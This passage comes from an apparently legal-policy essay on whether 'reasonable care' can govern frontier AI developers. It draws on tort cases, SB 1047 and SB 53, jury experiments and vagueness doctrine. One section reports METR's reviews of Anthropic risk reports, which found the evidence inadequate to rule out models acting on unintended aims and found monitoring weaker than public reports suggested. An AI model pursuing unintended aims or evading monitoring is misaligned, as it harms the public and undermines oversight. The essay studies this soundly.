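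That would identify an untaken precaution, but the court would still need to know its cost and how much copying it would have prevented. If the system launches agents thousands of times a day, an expert might be able to use the developer's records to count how often they copy protected work with and without the approval step. The formula should therefore work better for frequent, modest harms from AI than for the catastrophes that SB 1047 was about.

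For catastrophes, weighing a precaution's cost against the risk moves most of the judgement into the estimates. Jurors have to answer three questions in place of whether the developer was "reasonable": how likely an unprecedented event was, how far an imperfect test would have reduced that likelihood, and whose costs to count. Two honest experts could reach estimates that differ by a factor of ten.

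The formula can still narrow the argument. In the example, the two sides would be arguing about whether the test reduced the risk by more than 0.2 points, and evidence of how often it finds known dangers would bear directly on that. Some precautions could be judged without a good estimate. A $10,000 filter would be worth installing if it reduced the risk of the $1 billion harm by one in 100,000, so a developer that left it out would need strong evidence that it was useless. A $50 million precaution could not be worth its cost, because removing the entire risk would prevent only $5 million in expected harm. For the $2 million test, jurors would still have to choose between one expert's estimate that it reduces the risk by 0.3 points and another's estimate of 0.03.

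## Using industry practice as the measure

Jurors who can't choose between two experts' estimates could look at what other developers do. If five of the six companies that make similar models run the $2 million test, the sixth will have trouble explaining why it didn't. Lawyers call the usual practice in a trade its custom. Courts accept custom as evidence of reasonable care because it suggests that a precaution is affordable and that people who know the work consider it worthwhile.

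But suppose all six companies skip the test. If reasonable care is simply what developers do, none of them has been careless, and they could lower the standard further by all doing less. The phrase "reasonable care" would still have a meaning, but the companies would be setting their own duty. This is the most practical form of the circularity charge.

### The tugs without radios

Learned Hand dealt with this problem in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), fifteen years before he wrote his formula. In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *T.J. Hooper*, were towing barges of coal from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Forecasters had broadcast a warning by radio, and the masters of some other tugs had heard it and taken shelter, but neither of these two had a working receiver. The owners of the coal sued the barge company, which then sued the owner of the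 tugs. The trial court held the barge company and the tug owner liable because all the vessels were unseaworthy, or unfit for the voyage, according to Casebriefs' *The T. J. Hooper*.

Only one line supplied its tugs with radios. The others, like this tug owner, left it to their crews. Hand still upheld the decision against the owner, because a receiver cost little and worked reasonably well, and with one the masters would have heard the forecast. He accepted that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, but he wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. He held that courts must decide what care is required, because there are "precautions so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". Judges were still quoting these lines in 2000, as the cases collected in Go Syfert's *The Tj Hooper, 60 F.2d 737 (2d Cir. 1932)* show.

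The case established that custom is evidence of reasonable care but doesn't define it. Outside medicine, an American defendant can't defeat a negligence claim just by proving that it followed industry custom.

The T.J. Hooper gives weaker support for overriding a custom that a whole trade follows. Hand found no custom about radios, since only some tugs had them, and he concluded that the owners who had bought them were right and the rest too slack. The trial judge had gone further and found that radios were in almost universal use. So neither judge had to fault an owner for omitting a precaution that the whole trade omitted. In one later decision, extracted on vLex, the court read the case narrowly, as allowing a court to override custom only when new technology has made the custom negligent.

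Hand avoided circularity by relying on facts that did not depend on what tug owners thought. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) traces the result to the price of a radio compared with the value of the lost cargo. Both figures were easy to find, and the tugs that had sheltered from the gale showed that the precaution worked.

### Why doctors get more deference

English law lets doctors rely much more on professional practice. The leading case is *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). The hospital gave John Bolam electroconvulsive therapy for depression without giving him a muscle relaxant or holding him down, and the convulsions fractured his hips. Doctors at the time were divided over relaxants, which carried a small risk of death. The judge, McNair, told the jury that a doctor was not negligent if he followed a practice that a responsible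 body of medical opinion accepted as proper, even if other doctors disagreed. The jury found for the hospital.

Under this test a doctor doesn't even need to follow the usual practice. A respectable minority is enough.

In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords held that expert opinion protects a doctor only if it has a logical basis, meaning that the experts have weighed the risks against the benefits and reached a conclusion they can defend. A doctor did not come when nurses called her to a two-year-old boy who was struggling to breathe, and he suffered a cardiac arrest and severe brain damage. She said she would not have put a tube into his windpipe even if she had come, and the experts disagreed about whether that would have been acceptable. Lord Browne-Wilkinson expected judges to reject medical opinion only rarely, and he did not reject the opinion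 supporting the doctor here, so the boy's family lost.

He drew on an earlier case about lawyers. Solicitors in Hong Kong usually handed over a buyer's money in return for a promise from the seller's solicitor to send the title documents. One seller's solicitor disappeared with the money. Nearly all Hong Kong solicitors would have handled the purchase as the buyer's solicitors did, but in 1984 the Privy Council, then Hong Kong's highest court of appeal, found them negligent because they could easily have avoided an obvious risk.

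The reasons for trusting doctors apply only weakly to AI developers. Doctors have a common training and a licensing body that can bar them from practising. In Bolam's case the hospital was choosing between two risks to the same patient, because the relaxant carried a danger of its own. A developer that skips a test saves its own time and money, while strangers bear the risk. Experts also disagree so widely about AI safety that, under the *Bolam* test, almost any developer could find a respectable group to support what it had done. The *Bolitho* requirement for reasoning would be more useful, because a court could ask whether the developer had weighed the danger at all.

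### The loop in SB 1047

Under section 22603(a)(3)(A) of SB 1047, the protections in a developer's own safety and security protocol had to be enough to satisfy its duty of reasonable care. Section 22606(b) then listed what a court would consider in deciding whether the developer had met that duty:

- the quality of its protocol
- how faithfully it had followed the protocol
- whether the protocol and its implementation were inferior, comparable or superior to those of developers of similarly powerful models
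- how rigorously it had investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risks of critical harm

A court could decide whether a protocol met the first provision only if it knew how much care was reasonable. Under the second provision, it would judge this partly by the quality of the protocol. If a good protocol is just one that satisfies the duty of reasonable care, the provisions refer to each other and a court can't determine from either how much care is required.

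The second item on the list avoids circularity because it compares a company's conduct with a written protocol. If the protocol requires three weeks of testing and the company's records show two, the company has not followed it. However, a company could fully comply with a weak protocol.

The comparison with other developers has the weakness of any test based on custom. Suppose three companies test their models for two, three and four weeks. If each cuts a week, the middle company is still comparable with its rivals, although its models have become more dangerous. The company with the most powerful model might have nobody to compare itself with. Companies would also have published only redacted protocols, so a developer could not have read in full the documents that a court would measure it against, though the Attorney General could have asked for the complete versions.

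Courts have had the same trouble in shipping cases. In *Poignant v. United States* (1955), according to vLex, one judge complained that his colleagues seemed to want proof that "comparable vessels generally are provided with chutes", though they had qualified this in a footnote citing *The T.J. Hooper*.

SB 1047 offered several ways to avoid this circularity. A court could have judged a protocol's quality by how often its tests found dangers planted in a model, without first deciding what reasonable care means. The bill also defined the harms that the protocol had to guard against, and developers could not change them. The fourth item concerned the risk and what the company had done about it, much as courts applying *Bolitho* ask whether doctors weighed the dangers.

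Most importantly, all four considerations were "relevant but not conclusive", and the list did not exclude others. A court could have considered the cost of another week of testing, or heard from an expert who thought the entire industry was lax. It could have found a company careless even if its protocol was the best available, or cleared one with a below-average protocol because its model was less dangerous. If the bill had made the comparison with industry practice conclusive, developers would have set their own standard. The bill instead let courts depart from industry practice but did not specify what to use in its place, so the result would have depended on the evidence and on how willing the judge or jury was to disagree with the industry.

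The California bill's references to best practice might have raised the standard. The bill would have required developers to review their protocols every year to account for changes in "industry best practices". If one company had found a better test, its competitors would have had to consider it, though not adopt it, even if most of them were not yet using it.

### Frameworks that companies write for themselves

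SB 53 is not circular in this way, because it does not require a company's published framework to meet a duty of reasonable care. It measures the company's precautions only against the company's own promises.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), arguing against using SB 53 as a national standard, objects that a company could satisfy the law by announcing that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. A company could also drop a promise by publishing a new version of its framework. ARI adds that the law has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their promises, so the state has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. ARI is describing the worst case, though. The law requires companies to explain material changes to their frameworks within 30 days, and a company that announced it did nothing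 would probably alarm its customers and staff.

Anthropic's documents show a less extreme version of the problem. The company has a voluntary safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and a "frontier compliance framework". Nathan Calvin, a campaigner for AI safety laws, criticised the compliance framework as weaker and said it contained nothing binding about how Anthropic uses its models internally. He also complained that version 3 of the voluntary policy had dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop, regardless of its competitors, if it could not show that the risk was under control. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, defended both documents as necessary for flexibility, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

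In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the new version of the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic could change it at any time. Anthropic has since revised the policy, and its August 2026 *Risk Report* lists updated thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for AI that helps develop new biological and chemical weapons.

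Amodei's defence has some force. A company that promised in 2024 to run a particular test might have learned by 2026 that the test was useless, and a law that held it to the old promise would waste effort. But a company that is free to drop useless promises can also drop one because it has become expensive. A duty of reasonable care would help courts tell the two cases apart, because they could ask whether the company had a good reason for the change.

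### How published promises could become a custom

SB 53's frameworks could still affect an ordinary negligence claim. Someone injured by a model could use the published frameworks to show a jury that every other developer promised a test the defendant never ran. Claimants could seldom do this when companies kept their safety practices private. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary AI standards already carry legal force in this way. That is true in the sense that a court may treat the standards as evidence, but under *The T.J. Hooper* it could still find them too weak.

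A framework is also only a promise, so it may not reflect what firms actually do, which is what determines custom. If five companies promise a test and three of them quietly skip it, the custom is weaker than their frameworks suggest. SB 53's penalties for breaking a framework should narrow that gap, provided that breaches are discovered.

The defendant's own framework could count against it too. American courts generally treat a company's internal rules as evidence at most, partly because a firm that set itself high standards would otherwise be worse off than one that set none. Some of that unfairness remains, so a lawyer who expects a jury to read the framework may advise the company to promise less. If every company takes that advice, the published custom becomes weaker.

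A developer that had skipped a test could then cite its rivals' frameworks to show the jury that none of them had promised to run it either. This would not be a complete defence, but it would make the claimant's task much harder. In The T.J. Hooper, Judge Hand could point to a line of tugs with radios and to masters who had heard the forecast. If practice were weak across the industry, a claimant would have no careful company to cite and would have to persuade the jury that the test was worth its cost. That is very difficult for catastrophic risks because the estimates are so uncertain, so jurors would be most tempted to rely on industry custom in the cases where it is least reliable.

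The small number of developers makes this worse. Hundreds of tug owners could hardly have agreed to do without radios, but a handful of AI companies watch one another closely, and each can shift average practice. Even without an agreement, competition could push them all to shorten testing. It could also push them to improve their safeguards, which is the idea behind Amodei's "race to the top". A company that adopts a good safeguard shows that it is affordable and gives future claimants the example they need.

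### What outsiders can judge

All these comparisons require someone outside the company who can tell good precautions from bad ones. METR, a nonprofit research group, has tried to do this by reviewing Anthropic's reports on the risks of Anthropic's models. Its reviewers asked much of what a court would ask about a protocol's quality, though they were not applying a legal test.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined the company's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting on unintended aims. The reviewers called their work relatively lightweight because they relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

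Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic claimed, but they thought this was mainly due to the models' limited abilities and much less to the company's safeguards or training. They found the report far from adequate to confidently rule out misalignment and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

A court deciding on reasonable care would need to make that distinction. A developer may not need elaborate safeguards for a model that is too weak to do much damage. The finding would therefore help Anthropic defend the models it had in July 2026, but not a more capable model with the same safeguards.

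The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report. These led them to think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A jury that used public reports to compare two companies' precautions might therefore be misled by differences in what each company had left out.

METR had much more access for a second project. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They studied how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic let them publish their main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that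 the redactions made the work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could have increased the danger by helping other companies go faster (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). The second reason is serious, but the redactions still leave the public to take METR's word for the conclusions.

Even a company's own threshold can be hard to apply. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. An official trying to enforce a framework would face the same uncertainty about whether the company's promises had taken effect.

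Reviewers can judge a company's reasoning without settling how large the risk is. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's February report, which had concluded that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR originally judged that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. A jury could find a company careless on similar grounds for releasing a dangerous model after an investigation that could not have justified the release.

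Outsiders can also examine several developers together, as SB 1047 would have required a court to do. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk from AI agents that the companies used internally. But they took part voluntarily, and Mother Jones reported in November that access for groups like METR still depended on company policy. SB 1047 would have entitled its auditors to any unredacted material they needed.

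## How consistently judges and juries apply the standard

Unlike METR's reviewers, most jurors in a case against an AI developer would not be AI specialists. In experiments, though, people tend to respond to the same facts in the same direction, and large majorities agree about some cases. "Reasonable care" therefore seems to give jurors more than private opinion to go on, since private opinion alone would produce scattered verdicts that are hard to predict from the facts. But people split almost evenly over other cases, and they judge the same conduct more harshly once they know it ended badly.

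### Between the average and the ideal

Tobia based his view that reasonableness mixes the average with the ideal partly on three experiments. In the first, he asked 48 people for a reasonable amount of 20 things, such as the calories a person eats in a day. He compared their answers with the average and ideal amounts that participants in an earlier study had given. The mean reasonable amount fell between the average and the ideal for 17 of the 20, when chance would have produced about seven. The pattern also held for legal questions. For example, people put the average time allowed for returning a product at four weeks, the ideal at six, and a reasonable time at five.

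Tobia, Hannikainen and colleagues repeated the test in ten countries for *The Nature of Reasonableness* (2025). They asked 2,351 people 33 questions, and each person gave either averages, ideals or legally reasonable amounts. In nine countries, the median reasonable amount lay between the other two medians, or equalled one of them, for at least 85% of the questions. In India this was true for only 30%, about what chance would produce. The result depends a good deal on these ties, and without them Lithuania's figure falls from 100% to just under half.

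The amounts themselves varied a lot between countries:

| | Average | Reasonable | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of notice from a landlord, Germany | 36 | 48 | 55 |
| Hours of notice from a landlord, United States | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Weeks of delay before a criminal trial, Germany | 20 | 6 | 4 |
| Weeks of delay before a criminal trial, Lithuania | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Loud events a year at a sports field, Italy | 30 | 20 | 12 |
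| Loud events a year at a sports field, United States | 12 | 10 | 6 |

The researchers recruited people differently in each country, so these gaps may not reflect national attitudes. Even so, two juries that reason in the same way could reach different figures if they have different beliefs about what usually happens. The pattern is also broad, since any German answer between 4 and 20 weeks would have fitted it. Jurors must also decide how far someone can fall short of the reasonable amount before being careless, which Tobia and colleagues acknowledge they did not study.

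Medians can hide disagreement within a group. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* asked about 250 people what percentage of its profits a car manufacturer should reasonably spend on extra safety features. The median answer was 15%, but a typical answer differed from it by five percentage points. People agreed much more about how many data breaches a technology company could reasonably have in a year, and at least half gave the same number.

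Some evidence also counts against Tobia's mixture. *What's the matter with 'reasonable'?* found that ordinary people mostly use "reasonable" to express approval, which fits better with the view that reasonable conduct is what people ought to do.

### Clear cases and close ones

In *The Empirical Reasonable Person*, Jaeger asked people for verdicts instead of amounts. In the first two of his four experiments, 210 Americans read a standard jury instruction and each decided four negligence cases. In one case, a man suffered burns in a crash because a company had not bought chemical trucks with reinforced sides. Jaeger told participants that either 10% or 90% of companies in its position would have bought them. He also varied the extra cost of these trucks. In the first experiment, it was either $25,000 or $75,000, against an expected saving of $50,000.

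Across all four experiments, people found the defendant negligent 77% of the time when 90% of others would have taken the precaution, and about half the time when only 10% would have. Whether the precaution was worth its cost made almost no difference, though it did matter in Jaeger's larger set of experiments on the Hand formula. These four experiments may have been too small to detect a modest effect.

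If 77% of people support a verdict, a majority of twelve people picked at random would favour it at the outset about 96% of the time. With support at 50%, a second jury could easily disagree with the first. Deliberation can change minds, so real juries may be more or less consistent than this.

People disagree even about some cases that seem clear in theory. In Jaeger's first experiment, 42% of participants found the defendant negligent even when the precaution cost more than it was worth and few others would have taken it.

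In the third experiment, Jaeger varied the share of companies that would have taken the precaution from none to 90%. Findings of negligence rose fairly steadily with that share, with no obvious jump at the halfway point, so a developer could not count on winning just because it did what a typical company in its industry does. Even when no other company would have taken the precaution, the average rating was close to the midpoint between negligent and not negligent. Many jurors may therefore be willing to find a whole industry careless, as *The T.J. Hooper* allows.

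### Judging after the flood

Something has usually already gone wrong by the time a court decides whether someone took reasonable care. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* distinguishes two effects of knowing the outcome. Hindsight bias makes an accident seem more predictable than it was, while outcome bias leads people to assume that whoever caused it was careless.

*Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) tested the effect of hindsight. Participants considered whether a city should pay staff to tend a bridge during the winter in case of a flood. One group saw the evidence at a hearing before the winter. A second saw the same expert testimony at a trial after the bridge had been destroyed. A third saw the trial and also heard the judge warn how hard it is to estimate the likelihood of something that has already happened.

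*When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (Stetson University and Temple Law School, 2023) reports that only 24% of the first group thought the city should hire the staff, but 56.9% of those in the two trial groups thought it should have done so. The judge's warning apparently made no difference. The city's conduct was the same in each case, but at those rates, twelve people picked at random would start with a majority against it about 1% of the time before the flood and about 58% of the time after it.

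The groups also differed in setting, since one imagined an official hearing and the others a trial. But participants who knew about the flood also thought it had been more likely, as hindsight bias would predict. The experiment does not show which group was right, and those who imagined the hearing may have taken the risk of a flood too lightly.

Tobia and colleagues describe a 1996 experiment by Susan and Gary LaBine about therapists who had assessed whether a patient was dangerous. Of the participants told that the patient had become violent, 24% found the therapist negligent, compared with 6% of those told that there had been no violence and 9% of those not told the outcome. Learning of the violence made participants more likely to find negligence, but most people in every group agreed that the therapist was not negligent.

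An AI developer judged after a disaster would have a further problem, because the disaster itself is evidence about how large the risk was. Suppose one expert had put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.2% and another had put it at 2%, and both seemed equally credible. A sensible estimate would have been 1.1%. If the catastrophe then happens, the higher figure is more likely to be right, and even an unbiased estimate rises to about 1.8%. Jurors would have to ignore this evidence because the developer did not have it when it released the model. A city could at least remind jurors of its long record of river levels, but no such record exists for a new kind of model.

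The flood experiment also suggests that a regulator's approval of an AI model before release would be a poor predictor of a later verdict. The regulator would be in much the same position as the people at the hearing. It could decide that another test was unnecessary and a jury could disagree after a disaster, even if both judged honestly.

### Firms that put the risk in writing

Records made at the time are a developer's best evidence of what it knew, but they can also count against it. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages after passengers in a Chevrolet Malibu suffered severe burns. According to the economist Viscusi, in *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000), the jury made this award partly because the company had analysed the risk of burns and the cost of changing the design.

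Viscusi asked almost 500 jury-eligible people to consider a car accident, and varied whether and how the company involved had analysed the risk. An analysis made punitive damages more likely, and even a sound one did not help the company. Awards also rose if the company had put a higher value on human life, as government agencies do, because participants used that value as a starting point.

MacCoun replied that this was unsurprising after the controversy over the Ford Pinto. Ford had rejected an $11-per-car safety change on the basis of a cost-benefit analysis. Jurors may object to a company trading lives for small savings rather than to the analysis itself. Viscusi (2002), in *Punitive Damages*, also found that the size of awards depended on how the company's analysis was presented at trial.

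Suppose an AI developer writes in a memo that a $2 million test would prevent only $300,000 of expected harm. Under the Hand formula, the memo would be a good defence if the figures were right. Viscusi's results suggest that jurors might award punitive damages because of it, which gives the company's lawyers a reason to discourage such memos. But punitive damages are a separate question from breach, so the results don't show that the memo would make a jury more likely to find the company negligent. Having no analysis is also risky, because the company may seem never to have considered the danger.

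### Judges compared with jurors

Judges may assess the risk of unlikely disasters better than jurors. In Viscusi's *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, almost 500 citizens made their worst errors in applying negligence rules when the possible loss was large but improbable, as it would be in many cases about frontier AI. A sample of state judges had more accurate beliefs about risk and were less inclined to expect companies to eliminate it. But Jaeger notes that in a related study by Viscusi, substantial minorities of judges reached conclusions that made no economic sense.

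These studies treat the cost-benefit answer as correct, although most American jurors never hear that test. Some of the "errors" may therefore reflect a different understanding of reasonable care. Training seems to affect this understanding. When Jaeger piloted his first experiment with a small class of law and economics students, nearly all of them applied the cost-benefit test. But in a survey of more than 600 American law professors described by Tobia and colleagues, only 40% thought that judgements of reasonableness should consider what is efficient, while 84% thought they should consider what is customary and 70% what is good or fair.

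Viscusi's comparison cannot show how often a judge and jury who heard the same trial would agree. His participants responded to written scenarios, and two groups can differ in their average number of errors but agree on most verdicts.

### From ordinary accidents to frontier AI

Vignettes (short written cases) are good for finding out what changes people's minds, because a researcher can alter one fact and leave the rest alone. There is no obvious reason why knowing about a disaster would stop affecting jurors when the defendant is an AI company. A larger disaster might affect them more, since other studies have found that people assign more blame when the harm is worse.

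The percentages are much less likely to carry over to AI cases. Jaeger told participants exactly how many companies would have taken a precaution and instructed them to assume that all the facts were accurate. A jury in an AI case might spend weeks listening to experts argue about such facts, then have to reach a verdict together.

Jurors might also struggle to picture a reasonable AI company. In the experiments in *How to make a reasonable person*, participants imagined a reasonable person by starting with the defendant and keeping the defendant's normal attributes. Few jurors would know which attributes are normal for a company training a frontier model, so they would probably depend more on expert witnesses.

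### Language models as stand-in jurors

A developer that wants to know how jurors would judge its precautions could pay for a survey or query a language model. Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, repeated Jaeger's first experiment with seven models and collected 5,529 usable responses. In half of the sessions, Arbel assigned the model a fictional persona with a particular age, income and political outlook. He ran each case in a new session so that earlier answers could not influence later ones.

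As with Jaeger's participants, what others would have done generally affected the models' judgments more than cost did. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only exception. But custom had about twice as much effect on the models as on people, and cost had about four times as much. Jaeger published his cases and results in 2021, so the models may have been trained on them. Arbel suggests that judges could use models to check their own intuitions, much as they use a dictionary, but should not let them decide cases.

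*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* compared people's answers to 25 questions with those of 26 models. The models usually came fairly close to the human median, but their answers varied much less than people's did. For example, most models said that a landlord should give 24 hours' notice. This lack of variation is a serious weakness in a tool for predicting verdicts, because a developer needs to know whether jurors would mostly agree or split evenly.

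Some of the human and model medians were also far apart. The median human answer for a reasonable number of days to detain an immigrant before deportation was 10, while the models' median was 90. For the share of profits a car manufacturer should spend on extra safety features, the models' median was 5%, a third of the human figure. The paper concludes that no model median was wildly different from the human one, which seems to understate these gaps. A company that relied on these models could badly underestimate how much jurors would expect it to spend on safety.

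Models newer than the ones Arbel tested may predict people's judgements better. To find out whether they can do so in cases about frontier AI, researchers would need to give the same cases to both models and people and compare their answers.

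## Whether the standard gives fair notice

A developer that can't predict how a jury will judge its precautions may complain that the law is unfair as well as unhelpful. In the United States, it could raise that complaint under the void-for-vagueness doctrine, which allows courts to strike down a law that is too unclear to give fair notice or to prevent arbitrary enforcement. The doctrine comes from the Constitution's guarantee that the government will not take anyone's life, liberty or property without due process of law. Defendants have often used it to challenge statutes that depend on what is "reasonable", with mixed results.

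### The shop in Hoffman Estates

In 1978 the village of Hoffman Estates, Illinois, began requiring a licence to sell anything "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". Shops that broke the ordinance faced fines of up to $500 a day. The owner of Flipside, which sold records, jewellery and pipes, asked which of his goods needed a licence. The village attorney advised him to clear one section of the shop "for his protection". Flipside sued, and a federal appeals court found the ordinance too vague, partly because it might apply to a paper clip on sale next to *Rolling Stone* magazine.

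The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside, Hoffman Estates* (1982), repeating the doctrine's two aims from an earlier case. First, a law must give people of ordinary intelligence a reasonable chance to know what it prohibits, so that they can avoid it. Second, it must restrain the officials who apply it, so that police officers, judges and juries don't make policy case by case. A law can fail the second aim without surprising anyone. If the police use a loitering law only against teenagers they dislike, those teenagers may know what to expect, but the law doesn't restrain the police.

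The Court allows more vagueness in economic regulation than in other laws. Such regulation often covers a narrow subject, and businesses have to plan anyway, so they can be expected to read the law before they act. They can also ask the regulator what it means. The Court also tolerates more vagueness when penalties are civil, because they usually do less harm than criminal ones. Requiring proof that the defendant acted knowingly or intentionally can make a vague law more acceptable, since it protects people who break the law by accident. The most important factor is whether the law threatens a constitutional right such as free speech. People who are unsure what a speech law prohibits may avoid saying things they have a right to say.

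Flipside lost because the law plainly covered some of its stock. It sold "roach clips", which hold the end of a cannabis cigarette, and displayed a marijuana grower's guide close to its pipes. To overturn an entire economic regulation before anyone had enforced it, a business had to show that the law was too vague in all its applications.

In a footnote, the Court distinguished an "imprecise but comprehensible normative standard" from a law that specifies no standard of conduct at all, and only the latter is void. This distinction closely matches the one between an open definition and a circular one. "Reasonable care" is imprecise but comprehensible if it directs a juror to facts about danger and cost, but it would risk being void if it meant only "whatever you find reasonable".

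Rice, in *Reforming Variable Vagueness*, criticises the Court for using a series of blunt categories to decide how strict the test should be. The ordinance did not fit them neatly. Its fines were nominally civil, but the village conceded that it was "quasi-criminal", and the Court thought it might deserve a relatively strict test because few shops would want to identify themselves as sellers of drug equipment. An AI developer facing a $20 million civil penalty for endangering the public could make a similar argument.

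### Turpentine, harvesters and sugar

The older cases deal more directly with laws about what is reasonable. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), prosecutors accused the managers of a turpentine business of conspiring to restrain trade. The Supreme Court had recently interpreted the Sherman Act, the main federal competition law, as forbidding only unreasonable restraints. The managers objected that they might go to prison because their honest judgement differed from that of "a jury of less competent men". The defence in the Ohio speeding case made much the same objection.

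Justice Holmes, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court, replied that the law is full of instances where a person's "fate depends on his estimating rightly" a matter of degree, with a jury later deciding whether he did. For example, whether a killing is murder or manslaughter can depend on how dangerous the killer's act was. The Court overturned the managers' convictions, but only because of errors in the jury instructions.

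A year later, in *International Harvester v. Kentucky* (1914), Holmes reached the opposite result. Kentucky let companies combine as long as they did not sell their goods for more or less than their "real value". The state's courts took this to mean the price the goods would fetch under fair competition and in normal market conditions. International Harvester was itself a combination of farm machinery makers, so to obey the law it had to work out what farmers would have paid under conditions different from those it actually sold in. Holmes thought this required a gift of prophecy that nobody has. He distinguished *Nash* on the ground that a long line of civil cases and familiar business practice made it fairly easy to stay safely within the Sherman Act.

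In *United States v. L. Cohen Grocery Co.* (1921), prosecutors charged a St. Louis grocer under a wartime law that made it a crime to sell necessities at an "unjust or unreasonable" price. He had sold sugar, including a 100-pound bag for $19.50. The Supreme Court struck the provision down because it gave no benchmark for judging a price, such as the grocer's costs, other shops' prices or what a family could afford. The law applied only to people who acted "wilfully", but that was little help to a grocer who couldn't tell which prices were unlawful.

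In 1925 the Court refused to let a sugar buyer rely on the same provision in a contract dispute. So a law can also be too vague to enforce in a civil case, even though no one faces prison.

### Judging an imaginary crime

*Johnson v. United States* (2015) concerned a law that imposed at least 15 years in prison on people caught with a gun if they had three earlier convictions for violent felonies. One clause counted as a violent felony any crime that presented "a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had to imagine the ordinary case of the crime and estimate how risky that was, rather than look at what the defendant had done.

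One of Samuel Johnson's earlier crimes was possessing a short-barrelled shotgun. The typical offender might keep the gun in a cupboard or take it to a robbery, and no evidence about Johnson could show which was typical. After failing in four earlier cases to find a consistent way to apply the clause, the Supreme Court held it void.

The justices took care not to threaten other laws about risk. According to a 2023 ruling extracted in Syfert's *Nash v. United States*, they did not doubt that a legislature could apply a "qualitative standard" such as "substantial risk" to real-world conduct, and they quoted Holmes's line from *Nash*.

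*Johnson* also weakened the rule that had defeated Flipside, so a law can be too vague even if some conduct clearly violates it. Justice Scalia pointed out that the Court had struck down the wartime price law although charging $1,000 for a pound of sugar would surely have been unreasonable.

In *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), the Court extended *Johnson* to a law for deporting immigrants who had committed violent crimes, because that law also required judges to imagine an ordinary case of the crime. Deportation is a civil matter, but four of the five justices in the majority applied the strict test because the penalty is so severe. The fifth, Neil Gorsuch, questioned why civil laws should get an easier test at all, since many civil penalties are now harsher than many criminal ones. If more justices agreed with him, AI statutes with large civil penalties would be easier to challenge.

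### Montana's speed limit

*State v. Stanko* (1998) is the most awkward of these cases for supporters of reasonable care, because the court struck down a similar standard for driving, an activity almost every adult understands. From the end of 1995, Montana had no numerical daytime speed limit for cars. Drivers had to go no faster than was "reasonable and proper" given the traffic, the road surface, their brakes and other conditions.

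A police officer stopped Rudy Stanko for driving at 85 miles an hour on a dry road with little traffic. Stanko had not hit anyone or lost control of his car. The officer thought 85 was too fast, but neither he nor the state's lawyers named a speed that would have been lawful. Montana's Supreme Court held by four votes to three that the law gave drivers no fair warning and left each officer to decide what speed was too fast. In a companion case, the court upheld Stanko's convictions for reckless driving, an offence that required wilful or wanton disregard for safety. The following year the legislature set a speed limit of 75 miles an hour.

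The court in *Stanko* struck down Montana's speed law even though the law listed conditions for drivers to consider. Listing factors, as SB 1047 did for judging a developer's care, may therefore not be enough to cure vagueness. But *Stanko* was a criminal case that divided the court, and it binds only Montana. Courts in several other states have upheld similar speed laws. California's basic speed law works alongside posted limits, which give drivers a number to start from.

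### The hotel company that was hacked three times

*FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide Corp.* (2015) is the closest of these decisions to an AI safety case, because it concerned a company's precautions against misuse by outsiders. Hackers broke into the hotel company's systems three times in 2008 and 2009. They took payment card details from more than 619,000 customers, which led to at least $10.6 million in fraudulent charges. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a federal ban on "unfair" business practices, sued Wyndham over its weak data security. Wyndham replied that the FTC had never told companies what security the law required.

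Wyndham argued that it was entitled to know the FTC's requirements with "ascertainable certainty". The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, said this demanding test applies when an agency wants judges to defer to its reading of the law. Wyndham had insisted that the FTC had no such reading. The court would therefore interpret the statute itself, and Wyndham was entitled only to fair notice that its conduct could fall within the statute's meaning.

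The statute gave that notice through a test much like the Hand formula. A practice can be unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. A company could therefore compare the likely harm from poor security with the cost of improving it. The judges accepted that some cases would be borderline, but they did not think Wyndham's was. According to the FTC, Wyndham had no firewalls at critical points in its network, did not encrypt some customer files, and let some users keep the default passwords. After the second attack, at the latest, the company should have realised that a court might find its security inadequate.

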